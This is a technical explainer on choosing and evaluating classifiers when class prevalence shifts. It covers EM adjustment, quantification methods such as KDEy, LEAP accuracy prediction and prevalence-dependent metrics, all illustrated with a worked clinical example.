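EM had been a standard method for almost two decades when Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) tested it on a large scale in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*. They used about 518,000 Reuters news stories in 37 subject classes. In each run they drew 1,000 stories for training and another 1,000 as the unlabelled batch, with random class shares in both. They trained four kinds of classifier, three both with and without calibration and the fourth only with it, and compared EM's estimates with a plain count of the predicted labels.

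| Number of classes | Change in prevalence error, calibrated classifiers | Change in prevalence error, uncalibrated classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% lower | 73% higher |
| 5 | 13% higher | 62% higher |
| 10 | 50% higher | 185% higher |
| 20 | 133% higher | 341% higher |
| 37 | 251% higher | 538% higher |

EM clearly beat plain counting only with two classes and calibrated scores. With many classes, it tended to assign nearly all the prevalence to a few classes and zero to the others. It also became slower. For calibrated classifiers, it took an average of 17 iterations with two classes and 415 with 37. In 9% of the runs with 37 classes, it had not converged after 1,000 iterations, compared with almost 100% for uncalibrated logistic regression.

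Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the prevalences have changed a lot. They include the last condition because they found that EM improved the probabilities most, or harmed them least, when the change was large.

The results for many classes may partly reflect small samples, since 1,000 training stories in 37 classes is only about 27 per class. Alexandari and colleagues got good results with maximum likelihood on ten classes of photographs, but their networks had learned from tens of thousands of images. Calibration mattered in both studies, but a team with ten classes and little data should not expect results as good as Alexandari's.

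Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested EM on a newer kind of classifier, mainly Jev. Jev is a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. It has not been trained on the user's task, so EM has no training prevalence to start from. They instead used the average of Jev's predictions on a separate set of texts as the starting point, which requires no labels. They resampled five public test sets to 50 class mixes and measured the expected calibration error before and after EM.

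| Dataset | Classes | Change in calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news sentiment | 3 | −2.7 |
| Hate and offensive speech | 3 | −1.8 |
| Question types | 6 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Requests to a home assistant | 64 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Requests to a general assistant | 150 | −0.1 (not significant) |

EM helped on the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated, though only modestly. On hate speech, the average error under shift fell from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating with bias terms on labelled texts and then running EM reduced it to 0.071.

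When Iqbal and colleagues instead started EM from the true class shares of the source data, the error on financial news rose from 0.107 to 0.172 rather than falling to 0.089. With this start, every untrained model they tested got worse on both the financial and the hate speech data. Jev's average prediction put 41% of financial sentences in the neutral class, but the true share was 59.5%. When EM starts from the true share, it corrects for this gap as if prevalence had changed, although the gap is a bias in the model. EM has to start from the prevalence that the model's probabilities imply. For a classifier recalibrated on the validation set, that is the validation prevalence, even if the training set had balanced classes.

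EM also cannot raise a probability of zero, because it only multiplies each probability by a factor. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of exactly zero for 0.4% to 7% of test texts, depending on the dataset.

The lack of harm with 64 and 150 classes does not contradict Esuli and colleagues, because each request offered only about 20 options, always including the right one, and Jev was already well calibrated on those datasets. In their main results, Iqbal and colleagues measured calibration, not how accurate the estimated prevalences were or whether they would lead to a better choice of model. They did check the estimates in a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimates got worse as the distortion grew, especially when the probabilities were underconfident, but stayed far closer to the true class shares than the old shares were.

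### Matching the distribution of scores

A third family of methods compares whole score distributions. The team records the score distributions of the positive and negative validation cases separately, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the scores in the unlabelled batch. The proportion of positives in that mixture is the estimate of q.

In the table of three scores, infected patients are split 60%, 30% and 10%, uninfected patients 2%, 8% and 90%, and the batch 31%, 19% and 50%. A common measure of mismatch is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A mixture with 30% infected is 0.12 away from the batch, one with 40% is 0.06 away, and one with 50% matches it exactly, so the estimated prevalence is 50%. If there are only two groups of scores, flagged and not flagged, the prevalence that gives an exact match is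 the adjusted count estimate.

Real scores take many values, so earlier methods sorted them into histogram bins. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, argue that this loses information when there are more than two classes, because these methods made a separate histogram for each class's probability, which hides how the probabilities vary together. For example, separate histograms cannot show whether the patients with a middling flu probability also have a high pneumonia probability.

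KDEy, a method from Moreo and colleagues, treats each case's probabilities as one point. It places a small smooth bump on every validation point and adds up the bumps within each class to get a distribution for that class. It then finds the mixture of these distributions that best fits the batch. The inputs are a vector of probabilities for each labelled and unlabelled case, and the output is the share of each class. Moreo and colleagues report better estimates than the histogram methods, and often better ones than EM.

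These methods don't require calibrated probabilities in principle, because the labelled and unlabelled scores are distorted in the same way. They can still fail if the distortion squeezes the scores together. Igiraneza and colleagues tested this by pushing all the scores towards 1 without changing the order of the cases. Histograms with fixed-width bins performed worse as the distortion grew, presumably because most cases ended up in the same bin. KDEy's errors also grew, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often. When the distortion was extreme, the adjusted count also became much less precise. The distortion made no difference to histograms whose bins each held the same number of validation cases.

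Igiraneza and colleagues found that eight bins worked better than four, and that 16 or 32 could make the intervals too narrow to trust while adding little precision.

### How exact the estimate has to be

To choose between A and B, the team only needs to know which side of 21% the prevalence is on. With the adjusted count, and rates that are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is

standard error of q = √(f × (1 − f) / n) / (TPR − FPR)

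where f is the share of cases that the classifier flags and n is the size of the batch. The table shows what happens if the team estimates q from a batch of 100 patients using A and then chooses the classifier that is more accurate at the estimate.

| True prevalence | Standard error | Batches that lead to the wrong choice | Accuracy lost by a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 points | 1% | 4.2 points |
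| 15% | 5.3 points | 11% | 2.3 points |
| 25% | 6.4 points | 30% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 6.8 points | 10% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 8.0 points | under 0.1% | 11.0 points |

At 50% prevalence the estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. But the whole interval is above the crossing, so the team almost always picks B and avoids the 11-point loss. At 25% the interval is about 14% to 36%, and the team picks the wrong classifier for nearly a third of batches. The average loss is still less than half a point, because A and B are almost equally good at that prevalence.

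The team could shrink the interval at 25% enough to exclude the crossing, but that would take a batch of about 700 patients even if A's rates were known exactly, and they are only estimates. If the team measured A's TPR on 100 infected validation patients, the uncertainty in that rate would contribute 4.2 points of error at 50% prevalence, and the total error would be 9.0 points. Increasing the batch to 10,000 patients would reduce the total only to 4.3 points, because a larger batch does not reduce the error from the validation set. In the simulations by Igiraneza and colleagues, estimates improved when either the batch or the validation set grew.

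Researchers disagree about whether a better classifier gives a better estimate of prevalence. Tasche and Igiraneza and colleagues both found that it does in their own simulations, but each paper also cites a contrary view. Tasche quotes George Forman as saying that a much less accurate classifier is enough for a reasonably precise estimate, and Igiraneza and colleagues cite a recent comparison by Schumacher and others, which suggests that a stronger classifier does not substantially reduce the error. In Tasche's simulations, where the true prevalence was 20%, a strong classifier with an AUC of 0.96 and 50 unlabelled cases gave 90% intervals that were 25 to 29 points wide, depending on the method. A weak one with an AUC of 0.76 gave intervals 47 to 70 points wide, though its training data also had a different class balance.

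The formula for the standard error supports them, because its denominator is the gap between TPR and FPR. Using B instead of A would reduce the standard error from 8.0 to 6.3 points when 50% are infected.

The choice of method matters less than the quality of the classifier. In Tasche's simulations, maximum likelihood gave some of the shortest intervals and the plain adjusted count the longest, but with the strong classifier their lengths differed by only about 4 points. Igiraneza and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that uses bins of equal size and accounts for uncertainty in both the labelled and unlabelled data. Once the classifier's AUC reached 0.86, this method gave narrower intervals than every other method tested. EM with calibrated scores came second, and its point estimate was slightly closer to the true prevalence on several of the real datasets.

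The standard error of 8.0 points is for the share of infected people in the population that the patients come from, which matters if the classifier will stay in use. The team might instead want the share among the 100 patients in the batch, which is easier to estimate and has a standard error of 6.2 points. Tasche compared intervals designed for each purpose and found that the ordinary kind, meant for the population share, was good enough for both.

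Correcting the threshold with a rough estimate of prevalence also does little harm. If the team estimates 42% when the true prevalence is 50%, it sets the threshold on the original scores at 0.13 instead of 0.10. Patients who score between 0.10 and 0.13 have a 50% to 58% chance of being infected, so not flagging them is wrong only slightly more often than flagging them.

Reporting accuracy requires a much better estimate of q than choosing a classifier does. Each point of error in q changes A's predicted accuracy by 0.38 points, so at 50% infected the prediction from the batch of 100 would have a standard error of 3 points. This error is the same size whether or not the prevalence is near the crossing, and it affects any method that predicts each candidate's accuracy from an estimated prevalence. B's accuracy does not depend on q, but its precision rises from 50% when 10% of patients are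 infected to 90% when half are. A clinic that wants to know how many alarms will be false therefore needs a good estimate of q even after it has chosen the right classifier.

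## Predicting each candidate's accuracy on the deployment data

A team can estimate each candidate's accuracy on the unlabelled deployment cases instead of working out which side of a crossing the prevalence is on. Researchers call this classifier accuracy prediction. A prediction method takes a trained classifier, the labelled validation set and an unlabelled batch, and estimates the share of the batch that the classifier labels correctly. The team applies the method to each candidate and picks the one with the highest estimate.

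Every method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled data has to assume something about what has changed since validation. An unlabelled batch looks the same whether its coughing patients have flu or a cold, but a classifier that labels them all "flu" is right only if they have flu. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) therefore restricts its method to prior probability shift.

### Methods that rely on confidence

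A classifier's confidence in a case is the probability it gives to the label it chose. Most methods for predicting accuracy rely on the outputs of the classifier being evaluated, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that these outputs become less reliable under shift. The scoring function from the previous section illustrates the problem. It gives only three different scores, and with its threshold at 0.5 it is classifier A.

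| Score | A's label | Confidence | Share of patients, 10% infected | A's label is right | Share of patients, 50% infected | A's label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Infected | 0.77 | 7.8% | 77% | 31% | 97% |
| 0.29 | Not infected | 0.71 | 10.2% | 71% | 19% | 21% |
| 0.01 | Not infected | 0.99 | 82% | 99% | 50% | 90% |

Average thresholded confidence, a method that Garg and colleagues published in 2022, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it equals the validation accuracy. The predicted accuracy on a new batch is the share of its cases above the same threshold. A's validation accuracy is 94.2%, so the cases above the threshold must include everyone with a confidence of 0.99 or 0.77 and about 43% of the middle group, assuming that scores within that group differ slightly for reasons unrelated to infection. In the outbreak, 89% of patients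 are above the threshold, so the predicted accuracy is 89%, but A's actual accuracy is 79%. The method assumes that a given confidence goes with the same chance of being right in deployment as in validation, but in the middle group that chance has fallen from 71% to 21%.

Difference of confidences (Guillory et al., 2021) uses a regression to predict the change in a classifier's accuracy from the change in its average confidence. Fitting the regression requires several shifted validation samples, ideally shifted in the way the team expects in deployment. For each sample, the team measures how far average confidence and accuracy have moved from their values on the original validation set. A team that expects only the prevalence to change can make these samples by resampling its validation cases.

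With two classes, this regression suits prior probability shift very well, because average confidence and accuracy both change linearly with prevalence, and so accuracy is a linear function of average confidence. When the infected share rises from 10% to 50%, A's average confidence falls by 7.6 points and its accuracy by 15.2, so the regression subtracts two points of accuracy for every point of confidence lost and correctly predicts 79% accuracy. With more classes, the prediction is only approximate, because average confidence alone isn't enough to tell which class has grown.

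Other methods reweight the validation cases by how common their features are in the new batch. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods make the common assumption that the probability of a class given the features stays the same. Prior probability shift breaks that assumption. Reweighting the three groups of patients while keeping each group's old accuracy would give a predicted accuracy of 87%.

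If the probabilities are correct for the deployment population, a classifier's predicted accuracy is the average probability of the labels it gave. After the Bayes correction to 50% prevalence, this average is 79% for A. Kivimäki and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2025. Like expectation-maximisation, it depends on good calibration, and it also requires the new prevalence as an input. For such reasons, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) treats the three problems in its title as closely linked. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each class, partly because class imbalance distorts calibration. MOVAL can also estimate F1 and AUC.

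### LEAP: solving for the confusion table

LEAP ("linear equations for classifier accuracy prediction") solves for the cells of the deployment confusion table without using the candidate's confidence, so it also works for a classifier that outputs only labels. With two classes, the cells are true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN), written here as shares of the whole batch. Four kinds of information restrict their values. The last column gives the figures for classifier A when it flags 31% of a batch.

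| Information | Equations | Values for A |
|---|---|---|
| The cells cover the whole batch | TP + FP + FN + TN = 1 | |
| The labels A gave to the batch | TP + FP = flagged share; FN + TN = the rest | 0.31 and 0.69 |
| A's rates on the validation set | TP = TPR × (TP + FN); FP = FPR × (FP + TN); likewise for FN and TN | TPR 0.60, FPR 0.02 |
| An estimate of the prevalence | TP + FN = q; FP + TN = 1 − q | 0.50 and 0.50 |

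The third row relies on the assumption of prior probability shift, because the validation rates hold in deployment only if the distribution of features within each class stays the same. The prevalence in the fourth row is estimated by a quantifier, here the adjusted count.

The rest is arithmetic. Half the batch is infected and A catches 60% of them, so TP is 0.30 and FN is 0.20. A flagged 0.31 of the batch, so FP is 0.01. The remaining 0.49 is TN. Accuracy is TP + TN, or 79%. Volpi and colleagues also give the two-class solution as a single formula:

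accuracy = 1 + q × (2 × TPR − 1) − flagged share

Classifier A's predicted accuracy is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.31 = 0.79. Classifier B flags half of the same batch, so its predicted accuracy is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.50 = 0.90. The team now chooses B, although A was more accurate on the validation set (94.2% to 90.0%).

Nearly all common measures are calculated from the confusion table, so once the team has the cells it can compute any of them.

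| In the outbreak | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| False positives | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| False negatives | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| True negatives | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 97% | 90% |
| Expected loss per patient, if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm | 1.01 | 0.30 |

B is better on every measure except precision, so a clinic that mainly wants its alarms to be correct would still prefer A. A method that predicts accuracy directly, such as difference of confidences, needs a new regression for each measure.

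With n classes there are n² unknown cells and (n + 1)² equations. For the three-class classifier G in the batch with 50% healthy, 10% flu and 40% pneumonia patients, LEAP would solve for nine cells. The three cells for correct decisions are 0.425, 0.09 and 0.22, which add up to a predicted accuracy of 73.5%.

### When the equations disagree

With two classes, there are nine equations for four unknown cells. In the example, the equations can all be satisfied because the numbers are exact. In practice, the rates and the prevalence are estimates, so no set of cell values satisfies every equation. The variants of LEAP differ in how they handle this.

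The simplest variant, S-LEAP, multiplies each cell of the validation table by the new prevalence of its true class divided by the old one. This is the same as reweighting the validation set, except that q is estimated rather than known. S-LEAP does not use the share of the batch that the classifier flagged. The original LEAP uses that share but, with two classes, omits the equation for the FPR. O-LEAP uses all nine equations and finds the cell values that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

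Suppose the quantifier estimates 45% infected when the truth is 50%, and everything else is exact. The three variants then predict:

| | S-LEAP | LEAP | O-LEAP | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| B | 90% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

LEAP predicts B's accuracy poorly because the estimate leaves too few infected patients to account for everyone B flagged. The equation for the FPR is missing, so LEAP counts all the extra flagged patients as false positives, as if B's FPR had risen from 10% to 17%. S-LEAP predicts B's accuracy exactly because that accuracy does not depend on prevalence. All three variants still choose B.

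The choice of quantifier matters too, because the adjusted count estimates prevalence separately for each candidate, from the share of patients that candidate flags. If by chance A flags 25 patients in a batch of 100 instead of 31, its prevalence estimate falls to 40% and its predicted accuracy rises to 83%. The estimate from B's labels may still be 50%, so the team would be comparing the two candidates at different prevalences. Volpi and colleagues get better predictions with KDEy, which matches smoothed distributions of predicted probabilities. They run it on a separate small neural network trained on the validation set, arguing that the tool for measuring a classifier should be independent of it. The team can then use one prevalence estimate for every candidate.

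*QuAcc* (2025), by the same group, treats the cells of the confusion table as classes. Each validation case the candidate labels is a true positive, a false positive, a false negative or a true negative, and a quantifier estimates the share of each in the new batch. This is valid under prior probability shift because the candidate's label depends only on the features, so the feature distribution within each cell, like that within each class, stays the same.

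### How accurate the predictions are

The first tests of LEAP are in a conference paper, *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*. Volpi and colleagues used 29 two-class datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and split the rest equally between training the classifier and fitting the prediction method. They drew 1,000 batches of 100 cases from the test data, each with a prevalence picked at random between 0% and 100%. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, for four kinds of classifier.

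| Method | Logistic regression | k-nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, unadjusted | 10.8 | 13.2 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.2 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 6.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| LEAP with the adjusted count | 7.5 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| LEAP with KDEy | 5.8 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 5.1 |

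LEAP with KDEy had the smallest average error for every kind of classifier, between 6% and 20% smaller than difference of confidences. It was less consistently the best on individual datasets. For k-nearest neighbours, difference of confidences gave the best prediction on 13 datasets and LEAP with KDEy on 7. The largest improvements over unadjusted validation accuracy came on datasets with imbalanced classes. On a dataset with 2.1% positives, the validation accuracy of logistic regression was off by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 7 for LEAP's prediction.

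LEAP sometimes failed badly. On the "haberman" dataset, its prediction for the support vector machine was off by 24 points, compared with 9 for difference of confidences. On "sonar", its error for logistic regression was 11.3 points, no better than using the unadjusted validation accuracy.

Part of the remaining error comes from chance. Even if the team knew A's rates and the prevalence exactly, LEAP's two-class formula would be off by about 5.5 percentage points on average when predicting A's accuracy on a batch of 100 patients, half of them infected, because the number of infected patients A catches varies from batch to batch. Volpi and colleagues also ran LEAP with the true prevalence instead of an estimate, and it did only slightly better than LEAP with KDEy.

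The experiments favour LEAP in two ways. The batches contain pure prior probability shift, which LEAP assumes. Their prevalences are also picked at random between 0% and 100%, so they are usually far from the validation prevalence, and unadjusted validation accuracy is a worse prediction than it would be in a clinic where the infected share moves from 10% to 15%. The later *LEAP* paper reports the errors by size of shift, and when the shift is very small, the unadjusted figure is often the best prediction. As the shift grows in two-class problems, average thresholded confidence gets steadily worse, while difference of confidences and the LEAP variants stay fairly stable.

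That paper adds 24 datasets with 3 to 26 classes. In preliminary tests for the conference paper, no method had stood out on problems with more than two classes, and even unadjusted validation accuracy did about as well as the others. In the larger study, O-LEAP with KDEy tended to have the lowest error in both settings, and LEAP with the adjusted count did much worse with many classes. All the methods became less accurate under large shifts when there were many classes. Larger batches helped O-LEAP more than difference of confidences, which often stopped improving beyond a certain batch size. The sparse version of O-LEAP is also fast, taking at most 0.1 seconds per prediction.

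For choosing a model, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than the average prediction error, but these experiments did not test the ranking. An error in the shared estimate of q shifts the predictions for similar candidates in the same direction and leaves their order unchanged. Errors that differ between candidates are more dangerous, especially when they overestimate the accuracy of poor ones. The conference paper found that predictions were worse for less accurate classifiers. The correlation between accuracy and prediction error was about −0.6 across all methods and −0.37 for LEAP with KDEy. The paper also found that average thresholded confidence often overestimated accuracy.

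### Choosing a new classifier for every batch

A team that receives its cases in batches can repeat the prediction, and the choice, for each batch. Volpi and colleagues call this transductive model selection. "Transductive" means that the procedure labels one particular set of cases instead of producing a classifier for all future ones. The steps are:

1. Train every candidate once on the training data.
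2. Keep all of them, and fit an accuracy predictor for each one on the validation set.
3. When an unlabelled batch arrives, predict each candidate's accuracy on it.
4. Label the batch with the candidate whose predicted accuracy is highest, and return to step 3 for the next batch.

Ordinary selection also trains every candidate, so the first step requires no extra training, but ordinary selection then keeps one classifier and discards the rest. In their experiments, which used O-LEAP with KDEy to predict accuracy, choosing a classifier for each batch gave higher average accuracy than choosing one once.

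The procedure requires the team to store every candidate, and the grid in these experiments has 110 of them for a two-class problem and 440 for a problem with 26 classes. Storing them is easy with logistic regression but hard with large neural networks. O-LEAP also needs every candidate to label every batch, because its equations include the share of cases that each candidate assigns to each label. By contrast, S-LEAP needs only a stored table of each candidate's rates and one estimate of the prevalence, so the team runs only the quantifier and the winning candidate.

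The method also needs a batch of patients. A doctor with one patient in the room cannot wait for 99 more, but if the prevalence changes slowly, the team could use yesterday's patients to choose today's classifier. If the batch mixes a quiet week with the first week of an outbreak, the estimated prevalence will be an average that fits neither week.

Finally, the classifier may change from one batch to the next, so two patients with identical symptoms can get different labels a week apart. Some of these changes are correct, because a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to be infected when more people are infected. But if the prevalence stays near a crossing, random error in the prevalence estimate will make the choice switch back and forth for little or no gain. Each switch may also create work for people who are used to the old classifier or have to approve the new one.

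### An earlier method that assumed no shift

Using unlabelled data to choose a model is an older idea. In 2015, Balikas, Partalas and colleagues used quantification to do this in *Efficient Model Selection for Regularized Classification by Exploiting Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to save computing time and labelled data, and they assumed that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution.

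Balikas and colleagues choose between classifiers using an upper bound on each one's accuracy. The share of patients a classifier correctly labels as flu cannot exceed the share who have flu or the share it labels as flu. Adding up the smaller of these two shares over all the classes gives the bound. The true class shares in the unlabelled data are unknown, so the method uses the shares in the training data. They train each candidate once on all the labelled data, compute its bound on the unlabelled data and choose the candidate with the highest bound.

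The method was tested on ten datasets of Dmoz web pages and Wikipedia articles, with 250 to 2,500 categories each, to choose how strongly the classifier penalises complicated solutions. Its results matched those of five-fold cross-validation almost exactly, and in one timed example it took 302 seconds instead of 1,310. It beat a single validation split when many categories had few examples. On one Dmoz dataset, a support vector machine chosen by the bound had an average F1 across categories of 0.47, while choosing on a validation split gave 0.41, averaged over ten random splits.

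When the prevalence changes, the bound is unreliable because it caps each class at its training share. Suppose 10% of the training patients are infected and 50% of the new batch are. A flags 31% of the batch, so its bound is 0.10 + 0.69 = 79%, which happens to equal its true accuracy. B flags 50%, so its supposed upper bound is 0.10 + 0.50 = 60%, 30 points below its true accuracy of 90%. The team therefore picks A. A rule that flags nobody would score even higher, with a bound of 90% and a true accuracy of 50%. The score is highest for candidates whose labels have the same proportions as the training data, and in an outbreak those candidates miss many infections.

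Replacing the training shares with estimates from a quantifier would correct the cap, and B's bound would rise to 100%. But Balikas and colleagues note that a high bound does not guarantee high accuracy, because a classifier can reach a bound of 100% by assigning labels in the right proportions to the wrong cases. The bound worked in their tests because the candidates were versions of one model with a single setting changed. LEAP also uses the rates from the validation set, so it can distinguish a good classifier from one that only gets the proportions right.

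### Using the uncertainty of a prediction

The team cannot judge from a single predicted accuracy how far to trust it. In the *LEAP* paper, Volpi and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals by resampling each batch of 500 cases 500 times. O-LEAP's intervals were narrow but often missed the true accuracy. Difference of confidences gave wider intervals that missed it less often, but still too often. One likely reason is that resampling the batch leaves out the uncertainty in the rates estimated from the validation set.

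Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three algorithms, two built on quantifiers and one Bayesian, that return a measure of uncertainty with each accuracy estimate. They report that the algorithms are competitive with strong existing methods, and that one of them often has the best balance between an accurate estimate and a good interval.

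Other work estimates how uncertain the prevalence is, and the team can carry that uncertainty over to each candidate's accuracy. In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) developed a Bayesian version of KDEy that returns a probability distribution over the possible class shares instead of a single estimate. They also corrected a flaw in the original, whose smooth bumps put some weight on impossible values, such as probabilities below zero. On 42 datasets with 2 to 100 classes, the new method was competitive with the best existing quantifiers.

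*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) computes an interval for each cell of the validation confusion matrix and for each share of predicted labels in the batch, then finds every set of class weights (new prevalence divided by old) compatible with all the intervals. The method uses no prior distribution. The region it finds contains the true weights with at least the stated probability, even in small samples, and is never wider than the region from an earlier method that solved the equations for the weights with intervals in place of numbers.

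When prevalence is uncertain, a selector should estimate a range for the difference between two candidates' accuracies, not a separate range for each accuracy. Suppose a new classifier has the same TNR as A, 0.98, and a slightly higher TPR, 0.62. If the team knows only that prevalence is between 37% and 63%, the new classifier's accuracy is between 75% and 85%, and A's is between 74% and 84%. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the new classifier is more accurate than A at every prevalence between 37% and 63%.

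For A and B, the same range of prevalence puts B ahead by 6 to 16 points, so the team can confidently switch to B. If a batch of 100 gives a range of 14% to 36%, A could lead by up to 2.7 points or B by up to 5.7. The team could then keep its current classifier, wait for a larger batch, or label some cases. With many classes, it could search the region of weights from Li, Han and Ma's method for the smallest lead of one candidate over another. This is a standard linear programme if the team treats the validation rates as exact, because accuracy is a weighted sum of the validation results.

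If switching is free and the team only wants the highest expected accuracy, uncertainty about the prevalence q does not change the choice. Each candidate's accuracy is linear in q, so its average over the plausible prevalences equals its accuracy at the average prevalence. The uncertainty matters when switching has a cost, when the team can pay for more labels, or when it selects on a measure that is not linear in q, such as F1.

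## Choosing without knowing the deployment prevalence

Reweighting, quantification and accuracy prediction all need a value for q or a batch of deployment cases. A team often has to choose a classifier before it has either, for example when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool ahead of an outbreak, or when a supplier sells one classifier to many clinics. It can then select on a metric that does not depend on prevalence, or choose the candidate that does well across a stated range of plausible prevalences.

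### Which metrics move with prevalence

Baygin and colleagues tested whether 22 metrics calculated from the confusion table change with prevalence when the TPR and TNR are held fixed. Eleven changed, including accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC, while the other eleven, including balanced accuracy, did not. AUC, which needs scores as well as decisions, also stays fixed, but log loss and expected calibration error change. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 0.1% reduced F1 from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, but raised accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90.

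The table shows which of these changes alter the order of classifiers A and B.

| Metric | A, 10% infected | B, 10% infected | A, 50% infected | B, 50% infected | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 21% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 12% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.90 | never |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | never |

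Precision varies a great deal with prevalence, but A's is always higher because its TPR is 30 times its FPR, while B's TPR is only 9 times its FPR.

F1 puts the two classifiers level at a different prevalence from accuracy. In terms of the rates,

F1 = 2 × q × TPR / (q + flagged share)

which gives 1.2q / (1.58q + 0.02) for A and 1.8q / (1.8q + 0.1) for B. These are equal when q is 0.084 / 0.684, or about 12%. Between 12% and 21%, a team selecting on F1 picks B and a team selecting on accuracy picks A. Of 1,000 patients with 15% infected, A finds 90 infections and makes 77 errors, while B finds 135 and makes 100 errors. Accuracy depends only on the number of errors, so A wins. F1 depends on the number of errors per infection found, which is 0.86 for A and 0.74 for B, so B wins.

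F1 does not count true negatives, the patients a classifier correctly passes. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, F1 stayed at 0.900 as the number of true negatives rose from 0 to 10,000, while MCC rose from −0.100 to 0.899. Choosing by F1 instead of accuracy only moves the crossing to another prevalence. Researchers often use F1 when positives are rare, which is reasonable because a classifier that flags nobody then has high accuracy.

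Brabec and colleagues plotted metrics against prevalence and found that the ranking of classifiers reversed on the area under the precision-recall curve as well as on F1. The curve plots precision against TPR at every threshold, and each precision value changes with prevalence by an amount that depends on the classifier's FPR at that threshold. The ranking can therefore change even though the metric covers every threshold. Their plots are illustrations and do not show how common such reversals are. They recommend that researchers publish the whole plot instead of one number, partly because anyone free to choose the test prevalence can pick one at which their own method scores best.

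Like Ferrer, Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test cases to match the deployment prevalence. They prove that, at any prevalence, the uncertainty in precision is no larger than the relative uncertainty of the TPR or the FPR, whichever is greater. For A, the FPR has the greater relative uncertainty. Measured on 900 healthy patients, it is 0.02 with a margin of about 0.009 (two standard errors), nearly half its value. Discarding healthy patients to balance the set would widen this margin.

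### Balanced accuracy is accuracy at 50% prevalence

Selecting on balanced accuracy amounts to assuming that half of the patients are infected. Balanced accuracy has the same value at every prevalence, but that value is the accuracy at 50% prevalence, so a team that selects on it picks B. If 10% of its patients are infected, the team loses 4.2 points of accuracy, and if 1% are, it loses 7.6.

Giving the two classes equal weight can also be read as a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. At 10% prevalence there are nine healthy patients for every infected one, so equal weighting treats a missed infection as nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 1% prevalence the ratio is 99 to one. Some clinics would accept those ratios, but a team that uses balanced accuracy because it seems neutral has probably not considered them.

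Testing at many prevalences does not avoid the problem. Suppose the team averages each candidate's accuracy over validation samples drawn at every prevalence from 0% to 100%. A fixed classifier's accuracy is a straight line in q, so this average is its accuracy at q = 50%, which is again the balanced accuracy. Drawing the extra samples takes more work and adds some sampling noise.

### What the area under the ROC curve averages

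*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proves that AUC, too, is an average of accuracies. The scores have to be calibrated, and the team has to reset the threshold for each prevalence. The average is then built as follows:

1. Convert every score to the probability it would be if half the patients were infected.
2. Draw a patient at random from such a balanced population and call the patient's score t.
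3. Measure the classifier's accuracy at a prevalence of 1 − t, with the best threshold for that prevalence.
4. Average over all patients.

The prevalence in step 3 is the one at which this patient is a borderline case. For example, a balanced score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 9, so the patient's probability is one half.

The prevalences that count therefore depend on the model's scores. The table applies the theorem to the two scoring functions whose ROC curves cross, treating each as if it gave only three different scores.

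| Scoring function | Prevalence | Weight in the AUC | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 3% | 31% | 96.8% |
| A's | 35% | 11.5% | 84.8% |
| A's | 78% | 57.5% | 78.3% |
| B's | 4% | 23.5% | 95.7% |
| B's | 15% | 26.5% | 90.0% |
| B's | 90% | 50% | 90.0% |

The weighted averages are 0.85 for A's function and 0.91 for B's, which are their AUCs. A team that compares them is comparing averages over two different sets of prevalences. More than half of A's weight falls at a prevalence of 78% and half of B's at 90%, where flagging everyone would be just as accurate. If the clinic expects at most 15% of its patients to be infected, accuracy at those two prevalences should not influence its choice, but it is the reason B's function has the higher AUC.

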